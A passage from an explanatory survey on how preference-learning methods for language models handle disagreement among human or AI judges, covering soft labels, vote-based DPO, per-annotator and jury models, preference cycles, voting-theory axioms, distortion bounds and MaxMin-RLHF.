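A hard label sets $p$ to 1. Since $\sigma(\Delta)$ never quite reaches 1, the slope is negative at every lead, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart. With a soft label of 0.6, the slope is zero when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.6$, which happens at

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

Training raises a lead smaller than this and lowers a larger one.

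Entering all five votes as separate rows with the ordinary loss has the same effect, except that the pair counts five times as much as a pair with one vote.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes soft labels as a natural choice when the right label is subjective. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests obtaining them by averaging several annotators' votes, asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly, asking it for a numerical preference, or reading the probabilities it gives to each verdict. Only the first method measures disagreement between people.

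Votes can also include ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each answer when it converts the labels in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3 into vote shares. Two votes for A, one for B and two ties give A a share of 0.6, the same as a 3 to 2 vote, although two of the judges had no preference.

Some datasets mix observed votes with estimates. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), if an evaluator has compared the pair, the target is 1 for the chosen answer, so a single person's vote counts as certain. Otherwise, the target is a probability from the base model.

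### When only a few people have voted

A vote of 1 to 0 and a vote of 100 to 0 both give a share of 1, though one vote is weak evidence that everyone prefers A. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, proposed vote-based preference optimization to correct for this. They start with a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible share is before anyone votes, and update it with the votes. The average of the updated distribution becomes the soft label:

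$$\hat p = \frac{v_A + c}{v_A + v_B + 2c}$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the numbers of votes. Setting $c$ to 1 treats every share between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary vote for each answer.

| Votes for A and B | Raw share | Adjusted share | Lead at which training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
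| 30 to 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.79 |

The 3 to 2 vote becomes a target of 4/7, or about 0.57, while the target for a larger panel with the same split stays close to 0.6. Even a unanimous vote now gives a target below 1.

The formula treats votes as independent, so its soft labels are too confident when a panel consists of similar AI judges. For example, if shared errors make five judges worth only 1.67 independent votes, a 5 to 0 vote becomes 1.67 to 0, and the soft label falls from 0.86 to 0.73.

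Cho and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, neither of which contained votes from a real panel. SHP comes from Reddit, where a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. Two comments with scores of 15 and 14 get a soft label of 0.52, but that doesn't mean 29 people compared them. For UltraFeedback, they raised 2 to the power of GPT-4's score and used the result as a number of votes. Scores of 8 and 6 become 256 and 64 votes, which give a soft label of 0.80, but this reflects the gap between one judge's scores rather than disagreement between judges.

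The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's after training on the Reddit data. Vote-based DPO uses the adjusted shares. The fixed target assigns 0.7 to every preferred answer, regardless of the votes.

| Training | Pythia 2.8B, Reddit prompts | Pythia 2.8B, general prompts | LLaMA 7B, Reddit prompts | LLaMA 7B, general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
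| Ordinary DPO | 52.9% | 55.9% | 42.1% | 32.7% |
| Fixed target of 0.7 | 50.6% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| Vote-based DPO | 53.4% | 57.1% | 51.8% | 55.4% |

Vote-based DPO beat ordinary DPO by about a point or less on Pythia, which is within the margin of error. The gain on LLaMA was much larger, but ordinary DPO had made that model worse than it was at the start. Ordinary DPO's score gaps kept growing during training, while those of vote-based DPO levelled off. The fixed target recovered 19 of the 23 points on general prompts without using the votes, so most of that gain came from limiting the gaps and only a little from using the votes to identify close pairs.

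On UltraFeedback, vote-based DPO raised Pythia's win rate on general prompts from 53.9% to 56.9%, but ordinary DPO scored higher when win rates were adjusted for length (58.1% against 56.6%). The models are small and date from before 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Weakening the push instead of stopping it

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses the vote share differently. Its version of the DPO loss multiplies the lead by $2p-1$:

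$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}(\Delta) = -\log \sigma\big((2p-1)\,\Delta\big)$$

The name comes from replacing each answer's probability with a geometric average of both answers' probabilities, weighted by the vote share. When the vote is unanimous, the multiplier is 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. When it is evenly split, the multiplier is 0, so the pair has no effect on training, whereas the soft-label loss would pull the two answers' scores together.

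The next table compares how strongly each loss pushes A's lead upwards. A negative number means that training lowers the lead.

| Current lead of A | Hard label | Soft label of 0.6 | Geometric average, share of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.07 |

The geometric average gives contested pairs less influence but doesn't preserve the split in their votes. With a 3 to 2 vote for A, training raises A's score relative to the other response's slowly but indefinitely. Unless other examples in the dataset counteracted this, the model would end up treating A as the certain winner, as it would with a hard label.

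It nevertheless produced better text in the original experiments. The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and measured how often its answers beat GPT-4's.

| Task | Ordinary DPO | Soft-label loss | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Helpful replies | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmless replies | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Plans for everyday activities | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |

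The soft-label loss did worst on every task, and by a wide margin on the plans. But on average it was the best of the three at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. Ordinary DPO predicted 94.0% of preferences correctly on pairs like those it had trained on, but only 61.6% and 66.3% on pairs that included plans by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

The researchers explain this with a simulation of 100 possible actions, some of which were common in the training data but had low rewards. A model trained with the soft-label loss matched the preferences accurately, but its most likely action was still one of the common, low-reward ones. A language model that always writes its most likely answer can fail in the same way.

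The test also favoured methods that train a model to prefer an answer more strongly than the vote share does. The soft labels came from one AI judge, a larger PaLM 2 model, and the same model judged the finished answers. A model that always gives the answer that judge prefers will win more often than one that stays close to a 60 to 40 split. A developer who wants the best answer by one standard can rely on the result, but it is weak evidence about a model meant to reflect several standards.

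### Soft labels from graded verdicts

*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simple vote share with a more elaborate average. Each annotator rates how strongly they prefer one answer on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The method turns each rating into a range with a middle value. For example, a slight preference for A becomes a range from 0.6 to 0.8 with 0.7 in the middle. The method then combines the annotators' ranges for each quality, gives more weight to qualities on which annotators agree, and reduces the result to one number, which is used as the soft label in DPO.

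The paper says that FGD-Align preserves minority views, but its weighting can reduce their influence. Suppose judges 1 to 3 slightly prefer A, with labels of 0.7, and judges 4 and 5 slightly prefer B, with labels of 0.3. The plain average is 0.54. FGD-Align first finds a consensus that gives little or no weight to outlying views, which here is 0.7, then ranks the judges by how close they are to it. The published settings give the most weight to the middle of the ranking and very little to the two ends. Judges 4 and 5 therefore get about 27% of the total weight instead of 40%, and the soft label rises to 0.59.

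The method predicted clear preferences well. On 200 MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it chose the preferred answer 90.0% of the time, compared with 79.5% after ordinary DPO on majority labels and 72.5% before either kind of training.

Pan and colleagues also used four AI models as a panel, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This test separates the effect of the combined labels from the effect of the loss. With ordinary DPO, replacing the majority vote with FGD-Align's labels raised accuracy from 78.5% to 85.5%. Also using the soft-label loss raised it to 90.0%.

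The evidence on contested pairs is weaker. The researchers scored predictions by how close they were to 0.5, whatever the actual split, so a model that always answered 0.5 would get a perfect 1, while one that correctly predicted 0.75 for a 3 to 1 vote would score only 0.75. On contested MultiPref pairs, FGD-Align scored 0.921, barely above the untrained model's 0.920.

The trained model also used more varied wording in its answers to prompts that divided annotators. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.44, compared with 0.23 after ordinary DPO. These answers may or may not have reflected more points of view.

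FGD-Align needs several graded verdicts on each pair, preferably on several qualities. It doesn't need records linking each annotator's verdicts across pairs, because it merges each pair's verdicts into one label before training.

### Why a soft label still gives one compromise

A soft label limits how much higher the model scores A than B, but the model can still write A almost every time. In DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, a model that initially wrote A and B equally often would have to write A 98% of the time to match a soft label of 0.6. With $\beta = 1$, it would write A 60% of the time, matching the judges' votes.

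Matching the vote shares may not serve users any better than following the majority. Suppose 60% of users want a reply like A and the rest want one like B. A model that chooses at random in those proportions, without knowing who is asking, will give 52% of users the reply they prefer ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), while a model that always writes A will give 60% the reply they prefer. A model that could tell which kind of reply a user wanted would do better than either, but a model can't learn to do that from vote shares.

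Sometimes the goal is to reproduce the spread of opinion. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model to match how Americans had answered multiple-choice survey questions. The average distance between the model's answers and people's, measured along each question's answer scale, fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on new questions. Adjusting one setting that controls how random the model's answers are gave more than half of that improvement without training.

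Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, for which 100 people had each given a short answer. The distance between the model's answers and people's fell by 0.07, to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The model also lost some of its ability to write creatively. Full replies to a grieving user vary even more than short answers do.

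A vote share also doesn't show whether the same people are always in the minority. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), choices between two answers may not be enough to separate groups with different preferences if the data doesn't show who belongs to which group. Remedies include collecting richer feedback, or estimating hidden types of user and training a policy for each. Other methods train a single policy with an objective that protects the worst-served group.

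### Predicting each judge's verdict

If the dataset records who gave each label, a model can learn to predict each judge's labels separately. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this for hate speech and emotions in social media posts. A shared language model, BERT, processes the text, and a small output layer for each annotator predicts that annotator's label. For each post, training uses only the output layers of the annotators who labelled it. BERT learns from everyone's labels, so the method needs less data than training a separate model for each annotator.

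Majority labels can be inconsistent when different people label different items. Two posts may contain the same insult, but one goes to three annotators who mostly find it hateful and the other to three who mostly don't. A model that learns from the majority labels is then trained on contradictory examples, even though each annotator may have been consistent.

On seven classification tasks, predicting each annotator's labels separately worked at least as well as training on majority labels. The spread of the predictions also tracked human disagreement better than standard estimates of model uncertainty did.

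The method needs many labels from each person. In the hate-speech dataset, 18 annotators gave 86,529 labels, an average of about 4,800 each. The 82 annotators in the emotion dataset averaged about 2,400 each. A company with a few dozen regular contractors could collect that many, but a survey in which each person rates five answers would not provide enough.

Davani and colleagues kept the predictions separate until the end, then took their majority vote to compare with the majority label. A developer can skip that vote and use the separate predictions, for example to send divisive items to a human reviewer.

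*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets the developer decide whose judgements count. The system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided equally between four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws juries of annotators who fit this description, averages each jury's predicted ratings, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

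Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries with the same makeup as the original dataset's annotators. The moderators' juries changed 14% of classifications. That figure doesn't measure whether the changes were improvements, which depends on whether the moderators chose the right people.

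The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a model that predicted one combined rating. However, it needs data on annotators' identities and personal characteristics, and it needs enough annotators from each group the developer might want on a jury. It combines the jurors' predicted ratings into one verdict only when it classifies a comment, so the developer can change the jury without retraining. If the verdicts were used as training labels for a language model, the choice of jury would be fixed in the finished model.

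### Grouping judges who agree

Clustering is a less demanding option when some annotators have given too few labels to model individually. The method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) requires only anonymous annotator identifiers and enough overlap in the items annotators have labelled. It calculates how well each pair of annotators agrees on the items both have labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa, and groups those who agree most. Each group's majority label then replaces its members' individual labels in training.

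The study used 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. It compared clusters with individual annotators on 15 of these. Output layers for clusters gave better results than output layers for individuals on 11 of the 15, and beat training on majority labels on all 15.

Some of the gains over majority labels are misleading. On the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, the majority-label model scored 26.5 on macro F1, which averages performance over the three labels, while the clustered version scored 62.3. But 66% of those posts were neutral, and a model that labelled every post neutral would also score about 26.5. The majority-label model seems to have learned almost nothing, so the gap reflects a failed training run more than the value of disagreement. On the Igbo hate-speech data, where the majority-label model worked well, the clustered version scored only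 0.3 points higher.

The number of clusters can also decide the outcome. Belay and colleagues normally used three, and they took a majority vote of the clusters' predictions. Suppose judges 1 to 3 always agree with each other, as do judges 4 and 5, and that the first group prefers reply A while the second prefers reply B. To make three clusters, the method must split one of these groups. Reply B wins by two clusters to one if the method separates judges 4 and 5, but reply A wins if it splits judges 1 to 3.

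These three studies classified text, and none trained a language model to write answers. A developer could give a reward model an output layer for each judge or cluster, but would still have to combine the scores to train a single language model. To avoid a compromise, the developer would need several language models, or one that adjusts to the user.

### Does it change the trained model?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared ways of handling disagreement by training models on the results of each. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, which produced 27,375 ratings. The prompts were about gender, and the 1,761 answers came from a model without safety filtering.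 On average, 3.1 people rated each answer.

Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but this counts any difference on the scale, including "agree" against "strongly agree".

The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used them to train seven openly available models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, through DPO. GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average change from the models' scores before DPO.

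| Treatment of disagreement | Labels in the training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | About three per answer | −0.242 |
| Take the mean, rounded to the nearest point | One per answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority, breaking ties at random | One per answer | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | One per answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | One each for about 15% of answers | −0.039 |

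Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did. But the amount of training data also varied. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, about three times the number of answers. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed left perhaps 260, so the poor result from full agreement may reflect a shortage of data. The researchers report using equal amounts of data when they compared demographic groups and training algorithms, but not in this experiment, and they confirm in their appendix that the full-agreement set was smaller.

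Comparing the mean with the majority vote is fairer because both start with one label per answer. The mean reduced toxicity by 45% more than the majority vote did. Keeping every rating did only slightly better than the mean, despite using three times as many ratings, so the amount of data can't explain most of its advantage over the majority vote.

This weakens the case that preserving disagreement was what helped, since the mean also discards it. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as ratings of 1, 3 and 5. But the mean does give a strong minority view some influence. If one rater gives an answer 5 for toxicity and two give it 2, the majority label is 2 but the mean is 3.

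Majority vote was also unusually weak in this experiment. Three raters choosing at random on a five-point scale would pick three different points 48% of the time. Real ratings are less scattered, but the label is still left to chance whenever three raters all differ or when there are only two raters and they disagree. The majority label was therefore often one rater's opinion, which probably explains why it did hardly better than a single rating. Majority vote would not have this problem if an odd number of judges chose between two answers.

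Lower toxicity doesn't show that a model follows its raters' views more closely. Raters disagreed about which answers were toxic, and some may have found a blunt answer acceptable. A model that refused every request would also score well on toxicity. Only one AI judge scored the results, although two human experts who checked 50 answers agreed with it 85% of the time.

### Rating scales and demographic groups

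Ali and colleagues also tested how detailed the ratings need to be. Training on the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when they merged the ratings into three categories and 0.198 with two. The two-category version dropped all the neutral ratings, so it also had less data. People gave all the ratings on the five-point scale, and they might use a shorter scale differently.

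The ratings differed between demographic groups. The paper reports that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure is a difference in odds. If half of women's ratings were above some point on the toxicity scale, about 45% of men's would be. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% greater for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% greater for Black participants than for white participants.

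The researchers tested whether such differences carry over to models by training them on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by a further 0.035. Emotional awareness, which GPT-4o mini scored as 0 or 1, was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with white participants' ratings than with Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant. Groups that rated the original answers as less emotionally aware thus produced models that scored higher on that quality, perhaps because their ratings were more critical. Because the scores came from GPT-4o mini, they don't show that these groups had better judgement.

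These effects were smaller than the 0.071 difference between the mean and the majority. The training algorithm mattered more than either. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, reduced it by 0.020.

Dividing raters by group also left most of the disagreement in place. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women and among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. A model trained on one group's combined ratings would still be a compromise between people who disagree.

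A fairer test of whether preserving disagreement helps would give every answer the same total weight, whether it had three ratings or one. It would then compare the trained models' preferences with new ratings from each group, including the people the majority had outvoted.

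## Combining pairwise votes when judges' rankings conflict

When judges compare three or more answers, the winners of the separate votes may not fit into any ranking. Suppose the grieving user could also receive reply C, two sentences that give the number of a bereavement helpline. Three judges with different priorities rank the replies:

| Judge's priority | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
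| Warmth | A | B | C |
| Practical help | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose three judges rank answers A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each judge's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. If three judges ranked three answers at random, a cycle would occur about 6% of the time.

A reward model can't reproduce a cycle, because its scores either rank the replies or leave them tied. If fitted to these votes, it would give all three replies the same score and predict an even split on every pair, although every vote was 2 to 1.

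### Cycles from one judge

A single judge's verdicts can also form a cycle, often because the judge makes random errors when comparing answers of similar quality. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to remove such cycles. An earlier version, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), reports that when GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem, its verdicts contained a cycle on 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems.

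*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found much lower rates of cycles with four answers per prompt: 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The newer models may be more consistent, but the number of answers could explain most of the gap. A judge with a fixed ranking who makes random mistakes on 3% of comparisons would produce a cycle in about 9% of groups of four answers and 66% of groups of ten.

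A judge can have a low cycle rate and still be inaccurate. For example, a judge who always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. With one prompt, Liu and colleagues' judge produced cycles in 6.7% of cases and was 85.7% accurate. With a more cautious prompt, which led to more ties, it produced cycles in 2.3% of cases and was 76.8% accurate.

Repeat labels can separate noise from disagreement here too. If a judge's choices form a cycle by mistake, taking that judge's most common verdict on each pair will usually produce a consistent ranking. The three judges in the table would give the same rankings again, so their combined votes would form the same cycle. One judge can also produce a lasting cycle without making any mistake, by choosing whichever reply is better on most of several qualities. A judge who compared the replies in the table this way on warmth, practical help and brevity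 would produce the same cycle.

### Removing cycles from a panel's votes

Hu and colleagues call their method preference-graph ensembling and denoising. It works as follows:

1. Have each judge compare the answers in pairs, and draw an arrow from the winner to the loser.
2. Combine the judges' arrows, giving more weight to arrows that more judges support.
3. Delete a set of arrows with the smallest possible total weight that leaves no cycles. An exact search can take too long, so the researchers use a fast approximation.
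4. Rank each answer by how many others can be reached from it along the remaining arrows.

This method provably recovers the true order with high probability if there are enough judges. The proof assumes that a true order exists, that judges err independently, and that each judge is right more than half the time on every pair that the order ranks.

In one test, three small AI judges chose among ten answers on five benchmarks, most of which had right answers. The chosen answers scored 53.7% on average with majority voting, 54.9% with the combined graph and 56.1% when cycles were removed from that graph.

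The researchers also fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the answers the method ranked first. A reward model scored their outputs about half a point higher, on a 100-point scale, than those of models trained on the longest answers. This test didn't include majority voting, so it doesn't show how much removing cycles helped.

### Removing cycles during training

Liu and colleagues' method, Topological Consensus Rewards, cleans up one AI judge's verdicts during reinforcement learning:

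1. The model in training writes several answers to a prompt, and the judge compares every pair. Ties produce no arrow.
2. A quick procedure puts the answers in order. It moves unbeaten answers to the front and answers with no wins to the back. When neither kind remains, it next places the answer with the most wins minus losses.
3. The method deletes every arrow that contradicts this order.
4. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, rescaled within the group.

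The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts with different rewards, five times each. GPT-4.1 judged the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 |
| Plain win rate | 51.6 |
| Random deletion of arrows in cycles | 51.6 |
| HodgeRank, which fits scores to all the verdicts | 52.5 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 |

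The 1.3-point gain over plain win rates is about twice its standard error, so it may be real. The lead over HodgeRank is too small to show that deleting verdicts works better than averaging out the contradictions. The gain over win rates was only 0.6 points with a smaller model and a different training algorithm.

### When the cycle is real

Both methods assume that at least one verdict in a cycle is a mistake, which is a reasonable guess when one judge compares answers by one standard. But if the cycle comes from different priorities, deleting an arrow discards an accurate record of what most judges prefer.

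Suppose 40 of 100 judges share the first ranking in the table above, 35 the second and 25 the third. A then beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Deleting the weakest arrow makes A the winner, although 60 judges prefer C to A. Adding more judges in the same proportions would not remove the cycle.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a voting rule, Ranked Pairs, that drops the narrowest majority in a case like this. A developer can legitimately choose that rule, but shouldn't describe the overruled majority as noise.

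Another option is to leave the cycle in place. Nash learning from human feedback, analysed in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), looks for a model that no other model would beat in more than half of comparisons. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the resulting model would write A 50% of the time, C 30% and B 20%.

Hu and colleagues also tried removing cycles from each judge's verdicts before combining them, and got worse results than when they combined the verdicts first. Their tests mostly assumed one right answer or ranking. On questions of taste, removing each judge's cycles first makes any cycle in the combined votes more likely to reflect disagreement between judges, an advantage those tests couldn't measure.

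### Four rules with four winners

Even without a cycle, reasonable rules can choose different answers. Suppose reply D offers a little sympathy, a little advice and a mention of the helpline, and a hundred users in the grieving user's position fall into three groups. The table shows how much each reply would help users in each group, from 0 to 10.

| Reply | 55 who want to talk | 25 who want advice | 20 in crisis | Average win rate | Average benefit | Lowest group benefit |
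|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 0 | 55% | 5.40 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 1 | 68% | 5.50 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 10 | 37% | 5.95 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 40% | 5.00 | 5 |

Reply A beats every other reply by 55 votes to 45, so it wins under majority rule. B has the highest average win rate, and C has the highest average benefit. D's least-helped group benefits more than the least-helped group under any other reply. The developer's choice among the four targets described earlier matters because each rule leaves different users with a worse reply.

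### Majority rule and the axioms

Majority rule counts every judge's vote equally and doesn't require anyone to measure the strength of a preference. The usual objection is that 55 mild preferences can outweigh 45 strong ones. Here, A does nothing for the 20 users in crisis. Majority rule also doesn't pick a winner when the votes form a cycle.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) ask in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* whether standard training meets two requirements from voting theory. Under Pareto optimality, an answer that everyone prefers to another must rank higher. Under pairwise majority consistency, if the majority's verdicts on all pairs form a ranking that a permitted reward model can produce, training must produce that ranking.

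They study reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, and assume that each voter's preferences also follow such a sum. They prove that the standard loss and a broad class of other convex losses can violate both requirements, even when every voter gives a complete ranking.

Fitting feature weights to pairwise votes can violate Pareto optimality by reversing a preference that every voter shares. In the proof, every voter prefers one answer to a nearly identical one, but the voters disagree about most other pairs. Changing a feature's weight changes the scores of all the answers that have that feature. The weights that best fit the disputed pairs reverse the unanimous preference, because getting that one close pair wrong adds little to the loss.

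Training on majority verdicts alone restores pairwise majority consistency, but no rule that uses only those verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality in this setting. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both requirements. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer with the highest count among those that some set of weights can put there without reversing a unanimous preference.

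These proofs show that failures can happen, but not how often they do. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing training methods. A reward model free to give each answer any score would satisfy Pareto optimality when judges compare all pairs equally often. Large reward models learn their features from data, so their behaviour may lie between that of this unrestricted model and that of the models in the proofs. A follow-up, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), studies what is lost by imposing both requirements.

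### Why ordinary training acts like a Borda count

The Borda count, a voting rule, ranks options by how often each beats the others on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to a mixed population's votes ranks answers the same way. They assume that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

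The reason lies in the point where the loss stops falling. There, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of votes that $a$ wins against $b$. The left side is the total win rate that the scores predict, and the right side is the actual total. An answer's predicted total is higher than another's only if its score is higher, so the scores must follow the order of the actual win rates.

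In the table, ordinary training would therefore give B the highest score, although A beats B in a direct vote and C does more good on average. B does well because 80 of the 100 users rank it first or second. The case for the Borda count is that it favours widely liked answers and needs only comparisons.

Its main weakness is that the result depends on which other answers are in the dataset. With only A and B, A wins by 55 to 45. Adding C and D makes B the winner, even though no judge has changed their preference between A and B. A developer can change the outcome just by choosing which models write the candidate answers.

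Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that judges may gain by misreporting their preferences. If 42 of the 55 users who want to talk ranked D above B, contrary to their real preference, B's average win rate would fall to 54.3% and A would win with 55.0%.

### Average welfare and what votes can't reveal

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives the classic argument for average welfare, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that individuals and society all choose consistently between risky prospects, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual benefits. For a fixed population, this is the same as ranking them by the average.

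Comparisons don't contain enough information to apply this rule reliably. If the users in crisis rated A, B, C and D at 5, 6, 8 and 7 instead of 0, 1, 10 and 5, they would rank the replies in the same order and so cast the same votes. But B would have the highest average benefit, at 6.5, and C would fall to 5.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average benefits, even with unlimited data.

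The Borda and average-welfare orders normally match if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. Ordinary noise is therefore fairly harmless, and the orders differ when groups have strong feelings about particular answers.

Asking for ratings instead of votes would in principle reveal the averages, but people use rating scales differently, and those who exaggerate gain influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

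### How much welfare a voting rule can lose

Gölz and colleagues calculate how far a rule can fall short of the best average welfare. They call the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average benefit and the actual one the rule's distortion. In their model, each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and each user votes according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{user prefers } x \text{ to } y) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

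Here $u$ is the user's benefit, and a higher $\beta$ means more decisive votes. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO.) If each user makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

If users choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6, and the best model could provide up to 2.34 times as much average benefit as the one the rule selects.

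The loss arises because votes understate strong preferences. With $\beta$ at 4.6, a difference in benefit of 0.01 raises the chance of a vote for the better answer by about 1.15 percentage points. A difference of 1 raises it by only 49 points, though it would be 115 if the effect were proportional. Many people with slight preferences can therefore outvote a few who would benefit greatly from an answer.

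Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. The Borda count has a worse guarantee, between 2.34 and 5.5 at this $\beta$, and therefore so does ordinary training without a penalty for drift. With the penalty, the distortion of ordinary training can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

The exponential case needs an unusual dataset, in which most comparisons involve a popular answer that the original model almost never produces. The penalty keeps the trained model from producing it too, which leaves two other answers to choose between. Their scores mainly reflect how each did in comparisons with the popular answer, so the worse of the two can have the higher score.

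In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and those the original model writes. When the two sets of answers have the same distribution, a version of ordinary training that caps the rewards matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. They describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

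This gives developers a reason to collect votes on their own model's answers, because a ready-made dataset such as UltraFeedback is more likely to have a mismatch. But the guarantees concern the worst case, and Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time, leaving out how a model generalises across prompts. Neither result measures the loss in a real language model.

### Protecting the worst-off group

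A worst-off rule chooses the answer that does most for the group it helps least. The case for it is strongest when a bad answer could do serious harm, as it could to the 20 users in crisis. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this rule into a training method:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's labels.
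3. Retrain each reward model on its own users' labels, and repeat from step 2 until the groups stop changing.
4. Train one language model. At each update, find the group with the lowest expected reward and raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drift.

The researchers also prove that a language model trained with a single reward model serves a group less well than a model built for that group would. Their lower bound on this gap grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences differ more from other groups'. MaxMin-RLHF still trains one language model for everyone, so it can't give each group its ideal model either.

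In the first MaxMin-RLHF experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The conflict was easy to resolve because each group was largely indifferent to what the other wanted.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and users simulated by GPT-4. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but only 42.0% when the first group was ten times larger. The next table shows, for one pair of groups, how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

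| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

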